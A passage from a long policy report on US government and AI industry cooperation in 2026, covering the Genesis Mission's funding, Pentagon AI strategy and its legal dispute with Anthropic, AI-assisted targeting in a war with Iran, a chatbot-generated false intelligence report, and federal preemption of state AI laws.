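| Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies | July 2026 | Over $5 billion | ChinaTechNews |
| Second-phase awards to 12 projects | October 2026 | $159 million | Department of Energy |
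| AI tools and computing from partners | November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Department of Energy |

These amounts probably overlap, and some of the money is not new. Lockwood wrote that the department had "recolored" the first $320 million as Genesis funding. That sum included $79 million for a scientific computing program that dates from 2001 and $16 million for an even older fusion facility in San Diego. The $5 billion is more than the White House's estimate of all federal AI research in fiscal 2025, so it probably covers several years or includes research that agencies had already planned. The partners' $2.5 billion is in tools and computing, not cash. If they valued it at the prices they charge customers, the figure would overstate what it cost them. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

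Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, has said that it needs more than an executive order to last. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he asked Congress to spend more on research and to write the mission into law. Critics replied that the administration was cutting the science agencies whose work it wanted to accelerate. In November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The dispute matters because moving money between federal laboratories would only change what scientists work on, without pooling any resources.

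The mission's March competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, and by October the department had 297 projects involving 369 institutions. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a project to simulate and improve the operation of its demonstration fusion device. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads another that will try to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day. Lux came online within the first year and entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*.

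The Energy Department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence." At the University of California, Irvine, the AI will help map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. This use has little to do with the superintelligence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought could provoke a war.

The department aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. There is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity, so it may be hard to tell in 2035 whether the mission worked. Many of the projects are only months old, and so far the department can mostly count money, machines and participants. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* calls the mission a "high-conviction bet" on AI and notes that the government has yet to explain how it will choose future priorities.

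### The grand bargain

In *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, propose a different division of labor. They accept that private money has served the United States well, but think companies now need help that only the government can give.

Buchanan and Collins begin with electricity, citing an estimate by Anthropic that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. China already produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Under their proposal, companies would pay for new power plants and transmission lines, and the government would speed up the permits. The government would also admit more skilled immigrants, since 70 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. It would also warn companies about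 foreign hackers and help them vet staff.

In return, companies would help the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and teach officials enough about it to make sensible decisions. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany was the first to master its use. They also want companies to do more safety testing with the government, and they want to keep Biden's 2024 rules against using AI for domestic surveillance or human rights abuses. If a single user could one day cause a catastrophe with AI, they think the government would have to consider sweeping regulation, even if it slowed innovation.

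This proposal is more careful than the commission's because safeguards are part of what the government and companies exchange. But it offers little guidance for when they disagree. Buchanan and Collins don't say whether a company that accepted help with its power supply but refused a military contract would lose that help. Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic, as the article discloses, and most of the government's contributions would make those companies' work cheaper or safer.

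They want AI to develop as American railroads did in the 1800s, with private companies doing most of the building and the government setting sensible rules. But the federal government also gave the railroads more than 100 million acres of land. The safety record also makes the comparison less reassuring than they intend. Congress did not require air brakes and automatic couplers, two of the safety measures they praise, until 1893, 24 years after the first transcontinental line opened, and thousands of railroad workers had died in accidents by then.

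### The August strategy and the September memo

The Trump administration adopted parts of this thinking in August 2026. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which the CHIPS and Science Act requires, acknowledges that private companies have "critical capabilities that the government does not possess." It calls for partnerships with them and for an end to "excessive regulation" that keeps industry from helping with national security. It also requires agencies to respect Americans' rights and avoid unduly slowing innovation when they protect sensitive research.

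The strategy's goal is "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but, surprisingly, only "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomy. This more modest goal is closer to RAND's view of the AI competition as a marathon than to a race with a winner.

The strategy also promises to attract "top-tier global talent," as Buchanan and Collins wanted, although the administration's National Security Strategy had said a year earlier that such talent "undercuts American workers," according to Graham (2026) in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*. The newer strategy's list of 15 critical technologies does not include open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The omission may mean little, since AI in general is a priority, but China's lead in open-weight models matters a good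 deal if winning the AI race means setting the world's standards.

The Pentagon went further in September, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered it to remove accounting and audit requirements that discourage commercial firms. *Pentagon Memo Seeks to Eliminate Industrial Base Barriers* (Edwards, 2026) describes three changes. The Pentagon will keep several suppliers competing after production starts. It will attach special oversight rules to particular contracts, so that one contract no longer forces a company to reorganize all its books. It will also rely first on the independent audits that companies already undergo. Deadlines for the steps range from seven to 180 days.

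The memo moves contractors from the government's Cost Accounting Standards to the ordinary accounting principles that American businesses use. Ordinary accounts show investors how a whole company is doing, while the government's standards control how a contractor divides shared costs among its customers. If a company makes civilian and military engines in one factory, and the Pentagon has agreed to cover its costs, the company has an incentive to charge most of the rent to the Pentagon. In 2025, the Stimson Center's *Don’t Let ‘Efficiency’ Result in Looser Standards for Defense Contractors* made this argument for keeping the standards.

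Feinberg responds that special rules have kept competitors away and raised prices, and that competition will protect taxpayers better. When the Pentagon asks, companies will still have to share the cost information they already keep. But four weeks earlier, in the Department of War memo *Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency* (2026), he demanded "maximum insight" into suppliers' costs, which will be harder to get if each supplier keeps its records differently.

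The effect on AI companies may be small at first. Fixed-price purchases of commercial products were already exempt from the standards, so the change matters more to companies the Pentagon hires to build custom systems. In Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026), David Berteau, a former Pentagon official, called the memo "a huge step" but expected "a long journey" before it changed contracts. The memo is also not good evidence that race framing weakens safeguards, because the rules it removes protect taxpayers' money, and other rules govern the safety of targeting systems.

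### From purchasing to nationalization

The commission, the Energy Department, and Buchanan and Collins all want government and industry to work together, but they would give the government very different amounts of control. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Form of pooling | Example | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Pentagon use of Google's Gemini | Investors pay to develop it, government pays to use it | Company | The military for its use, the company for defects, within the contract's limits |
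| Shared compute and research | Genesis Mission | Both | Depends on the agreement, often the inventor's employer | Usually whoever uses the result |
| Equity stake | Intel | Private investors and government | Company, which the government partly owns | Company |
| Priority orders | The commission's AGI program | Mostly government | Depends on the contract | Company, with some legal protection |
| Government-owned, company-run plants | The original Manhattan Project | Government | Government | Mostly government |
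| Nationalization | None so far in AI | Government, which also compensates the owners | Government | Government, where Congress allows lawsuits |

Purchasing leaves companies the most freedom, and the September memo is meant to make it easier. The main public benefit of shared research depends on the terms. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can usually keep inventions they make with federal research money, while the government gets a free license to use them.

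Equity stakes, unlike grants, give taxpayers a share of the profits. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, in July 2025. The Trump administration also holds shares in Intel, but it agreed to vote them with the company's board on most matters, which limits its control. Equity stakes can also create a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of a company may favor it when awarding contracts or hesitate to impose a safety rule that would lower the value of its shares. Intel's absence from the first list of Genesis partners is slight evidence that the government hasn't favored it, though insideHPC noted that the company might join later.

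The commission's proposal belongs in the middle of the scale because a DX rating would have let the government decide whose orders suppliers filled first. That power comes from the Defense Production Act, which also shields companies from liability for damages caused by obeying such orders. The shield is fair to a supplier with no choice, but it gives people who suffer losses fewer ways to recover them.

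In the original Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Buchanan and Collins write that DuPont and the other companies "profited by providing help," but that was hardly true of the Hanford contract. The government owned the plant and promised to cover DuPont's losses. An AI project on these terms would make the government responsible for the system and give officials the final say over its use. Today's AI companies seem unlikely to accept a one-dollar fee.

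Nationalization would give elected officials the most control and could end the competition among American laboratories to release products first. But it would not necessarily improve accountability. People can sue a company for a harmful product, but they can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and the main law allowing such suits excludes claims over many policy decisions and wartime combat. Secrecy could also keep voters from learning what had gone wrong.

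Taking over the companies would also be very expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. Buchanan and Collins note that a few American AI and chip companies are worth more than the entire Chinese stock market. The railroads offer a cheaper precedent. Washington ran them from December 1917 until March 1920, paid the owners rent, and then handed the lines back. But a president could not easily do even this without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it.

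## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to stop AI companies from putting conditions on how the military uses their products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, as part of a strategy that also required the Pentagon to accept more risk for the sake of speed. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its model Claude, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

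### What the January memorandum orders

Hegseth set out the strategy in a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He wants an "AI-first" force, one that redesigns its routines around AI instead of adding AI to the old ones.

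The memorandum starts with seven "pace-setting projects." Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to help with work from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, Project Grant concerns deterrence, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

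Most of the orders have a deadline, which Hegseth counted in days or months from January 9:

| Order | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each military department and command names three more AI projects to speed up | February 8 |
| Every part of the Pentagon submits a plan for hiring AI specialists | March 10 |
| The Chief Digital and AI Office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | April 9 |
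| Officials add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services | July 8 |
| The first users demonstrate the seven projects | July 9 |

Other orders are permanent. The Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose some of their funding.

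Hegseth also wants the military to draw on "the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in AI through partnerships with companies, and to use the Genesis Mission's computing platform. Esper called for a similar pooling of public and private resources in 2019, but he praised companies' freedom to choose whom they work with, while Hegseth wants to limit their say over the terms.

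### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Esper spent much of his speech arguing that the first country to master military AI would dominate. Hegseth treated the race as a settled fact in his memorandum. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins," mentioned "the AI arms race" in passing, and said the United States already had the lead. He never named China or offered evidence of any rival's progress, though the memorandum's classified annex may do both.

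Hegseth's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Speed matters most in a sprint to one decisive capability. In a race that lasts for the foreseeable future, an army that fields a faulty system can suffer the resulting accidents and loss of trust for years. His argument about "learning speed" is better, because soldiers who use a tool every day will find faults that engineers missed. But they can only learn from a system if someone does a kind of testing by checking whether it was right.

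In the most contested sentence of the memorandum, Hegseth asks the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means making a system do what people intend, but Hegseth didn't define the word and may partly have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, he didn't estimate the two risks, and he applied one answer to every use of AI. If a chatbot drafts a poor maintenance memo, someone loses an hour, and Hegseth is clearly right that waiting a year for a perfect one would be worse. But people die if a model picks the wrong building for a strike, and whether speed is worth that risk depends on how often the model makes such mistakes. The Pentagon would need testing to find out, yet Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" it should remove.

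Hegseth gave the AI race as his reason for accepting less certainty about whether AI systems work as intended, which gives critics of race framing unusually direct evidence.

### The older rules on ethics, testing and weapons

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which say military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must answer for what a system does and take steps to reduce unintended bias. Qualified staff must be able to examine how engineers built the system, testers must check it for its defined uses, and operators must be able to switch it off if it does something unintended. Four former defense secretaries called these guidelines "only a start."

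Hegseth's memorandum doesn't mention the 2020 principles. In a paragraph on "Responsible AI," he rejects "Utopian Idealism," bars models with ideological "tuning," and requires models free of company rules that could limit lawful military use. He did not repeal the principles, so they appear to remain in force, but he ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. An official who wanted to delay a system because it was not yet reliable could still cite the principles, but a colleague could cite the defense secretary's memorandum in response.

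A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An official at the time called the update "a clarification, not a major change," according to the Department of Defense. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but most kinds need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

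Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains the directive's main distinction. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The difference is less clear in combat. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The same type of drone can also fall into either category, depending on whether its users let it make the final decision.

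In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to a hasty revision. He noted that the current procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within a set area, can be stopped and can resist enemy tampering. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his warning that cutting these safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. But a revision could make the rules stricter, for instance by settling what a swarm may do when its target breaks up.

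The directive and the ethical principles are Pentagon policy. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in law, so the memorandum's wording suggests it could set aside parts of either one. It can't waive the law requiring realistic testing of major weapons before full production, but much AI software probably falls outside that law.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Early in 2026, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

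These limits were much narrower than Google's in 2018, when it renounced AI for weapons altogether. Claude could still help analysts choose targets for people to approve, and Central Command used it that way on the first day of the war with Iran.

Talks broke down in February. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply, and Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Hegseth formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, during the war. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

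The threat and the label make more sense together if officials mainly objected to a supplier having any say over how the military used its product. They are hard to reconcile if the Pentagon's concern was the quality of Claude, because the threat implied that the model was so important that the government might compel Anthropic to supply it, while the label implied that it was too dangerous to keep.

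### What the courts decided

The Pentagon based its actions on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It alleged that the government was illegally retaliating against it. The courts reached different results:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked the wider government ban on Claude while the case continued |
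| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to pause the supply-chain label |
| Late August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Found the Pentagon's action under one law unlawful |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the label under the other law, 2–1 |

District Judge Rita Lin criticized the Pentagon in her 43-page March ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Two weeks later, the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but refused to intervene. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI, according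 to *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). As a result, other agencies could keep using Claude but the Pentagon could not, MeriTalk explained. Contractors could use it only in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies with access to its most secret networks from one to eight. In mid-July the Air Force sent many of the largest contractors a stern warning letter about their software, with a deadline of September 1. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) opens with that letter and describes the government's approach to AI as "driven more by whim and influence" than by stated principles.

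A few days before the deadline, the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic again. It found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). By then the administration was openly divided. In early September the Pentagon reaffirmed the label despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the label still applied to the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

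The appeals court then sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

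The decision leaves the August ruling intact because the two courts applied different laws. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work because it needs only one valid designation to do so. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering seeking further review in late September.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's position rests on democratic control. Voters elect the president and Congress, who make the rules for the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. A commander who relied on eight AI companies, each with its own conditions, might have to check those conditions in the middle of a battle. The companies could also interpret their conditions differently, since even specialists disagree about what counts as a fully autonomous weapon.

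On the other side, a company is normally free to decide what it sells. "Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because autonomous weapons aren't illegal and the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law permits. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself but needs the company's agreement to change a contract. A company may also know better than its customers where its model tends to fail. If the Pentagon finds the conditions unacceptable, it can buy from someone else, as it has done.

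In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, divides the dispute into two questions. He asks who controls a system once the military has it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. The Pentagon has a much stronger case on control, because no army can depend on a weapon that its supplier might switch off during a war. That reasoning hardly applies to a limit that both sides can read before they sign. Nguyen thinks Congress should settle what the military may do, beginning with a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, so that neither a company nor the executive branch decides alone.

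The label is also harder to defend than a refusal to buy. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, but the Pentagon also told its contractors not to use Claude in their work for it. The appeals court accepted a security reason for this. If other companies conclude that refusing one use could lose them business with every defense contractor, far fewer will refuse, and that will weaken the freedom that separates American pooling from China's military-civil fusion. Legal and business risks were among Google's reasons for agreeing to "any lawful purpose" terms in 2026.

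### What former officials said

Former officials who commented on these events talked mostly about trust and law. Michael Horowitz, who worked on new military technologies at the Pentagon under Biden, has long argued that humans must remain responsible for the use of force. He questioned how the United States would benefit from losing "the talent and technology" of a leading AI company. He also doubted that this White House would observe the legal limits it promises in its own policy. Neither he nor Nguyen mentioned China in assessing the policy, though Nguyen referred to "strategic competition."

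The former secretaries of the armed services who backed Anthropic in April warned that the label would weaken the military. The idea of an AI race supports their case against the Pentagon, because a country that needs its best technology to stay ahead has a reason to keep a leading supplier even if that supplier sets conditions.

### The June national security memorandum

On June 5, Trump also applied Hegseth's approach to the intelligence agencies, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum and has four themes: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies are to obtain the most advanced models "without delay" and buy from several companies. They must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system or change it significantly without the government's knowledge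 and approval.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Many readers took the clause as a response to Anthropic, probably correctly. But its wording concerns companies that could stop or alter a working system, and it doesn't expressly forbid contracts that exclude certain uses. The memorandum also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," which covers part of what Anthropic wanted but would not prevent mass surveillance that government lawyers considered legal.

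The June memorandum is more careful about safeguards than Hegseth's. Trump required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defined each term, with "controllable," for example, meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it. He gave the defense secretary and intelligence leaders 120 days to produce standard testing methods, and called for a test range if Congress funds it. Horowitz saw more continuity with Biden's policy than change. But EPIC, the privacy group that had sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

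Like Hegseth's strategy, the unclassified text does not name China. Trump instead wrote of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries." An advantage over every possible adversary, with no end date, gives officials no point at which to decide they are far enough ahead to slow down.

### Less capacity for testing

Whatever the memoranda require, the Pentagon needs people to carry out the tests, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) found that it had lost many of them. In May 2025, Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees realistic trials of new weapons, and gave it seven days to comply. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office, which had begun to develop clearer ways of testing AI in spring 2025, lost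 staff in 2026 to a buyout program and a return-to-office order.

Congress tried to add capacity through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which authorized a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate models, and a committee to decide who is responsible for oversight. By August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. It had also missed Hegseth's July deadline for demonstrating the seven pace-setting projects and had said nothing publicly about their status.

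Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the essay's main facts are specific enough to check. Talk of a race may not have caused the losses, however. Hegseth cut the testing office eight months before he issued the AI strategy, and he presented the cut as removing duplicated work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The resignations came from policies that affected the whole civilian workforce. Still, Hegseth ordered faster deployment of AI when the Pentagon had fewer people to test it.

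Kane and Chaudhry describe what can go wrong in such a situation. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. The Patriot had been tested for decades and had one narrow job, whereas a general-purpose language model has many jobs and its maker may replace it every few months.

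### AI in the war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven grew out of the drone-video project that Google left. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

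A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many analysts work at once, so each target may have received far more attention than that, but the number of analysts still limits how much time each target can get. The quality of Maven's suggestions is also uncertain. In a 2024 evaluation by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but the Pentagon has published no evidence of it.

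On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab. Klare says it killed over 170 people, most of them students, while Kane and Chaudhry count 156 dead, including 120 children. American officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Central Command had reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started an additional, optional check. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse. He had earlier predicted that AI would be central to any war between the United States and China.

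Kane and Chaudhry have good reason to blame AI, but they attribute the strike to outdated intelligence and databases that did not share information. A strike planned entirely by people could have failed in the same way. Still, staff are likely to skip an optional check when they have hundreds of other targets to prepare, and such checks matter more the faster a system suggests targets.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

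*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, described a military mistake involving AI. An intelligence report that circulated in the military that spring, during the war with Iran, wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst responsible worked at Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarized CNN's reporting.

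Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, gives CNN's sequence of events:

1. The analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached a false conclusion about the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a formal intelligence report, which went out widely.
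4. The military planned to intercept the ship. Troops were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Officials took a closer look at the report, found that it was wrong and stopped the operation.

CNN attributed the story to four unnamed people. It could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. Many outlets repeated the story within a day without independently confirming it. A Pentagon official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or operations.

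Two named reporters at a major news organization published a detailed account from four sources, and the Pentagon did not dispute it. The incident is likely but unproven. One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a judgment. Nobody boarded the ship or fired a shot, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. But boarding a Chinese vessel on a false charge of nuclear smuggling would have been a serious provocation in the middle of another war.

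If the account is accurate, the military had already begun to act on the report when officials checked it, just in time to prevent the boarding. Earlier safeguards had failed. An analyst passed on a chatbot's conclusion without confirming it, and the report's polish probably made it look more reliable than it was. One of CNN's sources said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The sources also said that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no common standard for verifying their answers.

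The sources connected the mistake to Hegseth's push to use AI throughout the military. The account doesn't prove that the January strategy caused it, since the analyst might have used a chatbot anyway. But the strategy required the Pentagon to give AI to three million people and measure how fast it was deployed, without a matching rule for checking its output.

### The Pentagon's defense of its pace

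Pentagon official Emil Michael has emphasized that the military has historically used too little AI and now needs to adopt it quickly throughout its workforce, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. In the June memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for making agencies dependent on single suppliers. He also wrote that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians.

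By most estimates, the American lead in frontier models is less than a year, which strengthens this defense. Kane and Chaudhry report that approving a system for use on a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months. At that pace, American soldiers could be using a worse model than one China's army can download today, and they would benefit little from the lead that export controls protect. Even these two critics call the removal of old barriers "long overdue."

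However, that approval only establishes whether the software would make the network easier to hack. Critics worry about whether the software is right about what it sees and how it fails, which a capability test would establish. To speed up the security approval, Kane and Chaudhry would grant it provisionally and then monitor the system, but they would keep an independent capability test that nobody could waive. Their plan would give the Pentagon most of the speed it wants, but it would cost money and require specialists whom the Pentagon has been losing.

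The old delays have also continued despite the order to end them. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting a system approved in less than six months, compared with Hegseth's target of 30 days.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new command for drones and robots that a four-star officer will lead. He wants it to overcome a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technological change, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). The command would bring the military's scattered drone programs together and have some of the powers of a separate armed service.

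Hegseth named the effort to build it Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows helped a smaller army defeat armored French knights. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, noted that France still won the war. The comparison also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how an army can win a battle with a new weapon and lose its advantage over the following decades.

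The command's mission, approved by late November, is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange." That means destroying an enemy's expensive weapons with much cheaper drones. The mission statement does not mention testing or human control, so those would depend on Directive 3000.09, which Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

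Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader who has been running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project. His schedule calls for a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and a first working version of the command by October 1. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind. In the memo that set the schedule, West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

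## The race as an argument about AI regulation at home

Hegseth used the AI race to justify fewer checks inside the Pentagon. The White House, members of Congress and several AI companies have also used it to argue for preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law. Meanwhile, the Trump administration, which wanted companies free of state rules, itself took more control over the release of frontier models.

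### The ten-year moratorium

AI companies made the argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes several replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, citing a "global AI competition." Anthropic also wanted to strengthen "America's dominance." However, both Anthropic and OpenAI asked federal agencies to build up their ability to test powerful models.

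Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, held a hearing that May called "Winning the AI Race." He said that to beat China, America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said she wanted to beat China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

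On May 22, the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill was mainly about taxes and spending, so the vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

Senate rules limit budget bills to matters that affect federal money, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal funds. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also warns about China but called the moratorium too blunt. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She soon withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate, including Cruz, voted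 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

The senators still wanted to beat China, but most didn't accept that this required blocking state rules when Congress had none of its own to replace them.

### From the AI Action Plan to an executive order

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. In it, the White House told agencies not to send AI-related money to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It combined this push for fewer rules with a call for more testing, in which the Commerce Department's AI testing office would examine frontier models for national security risks.

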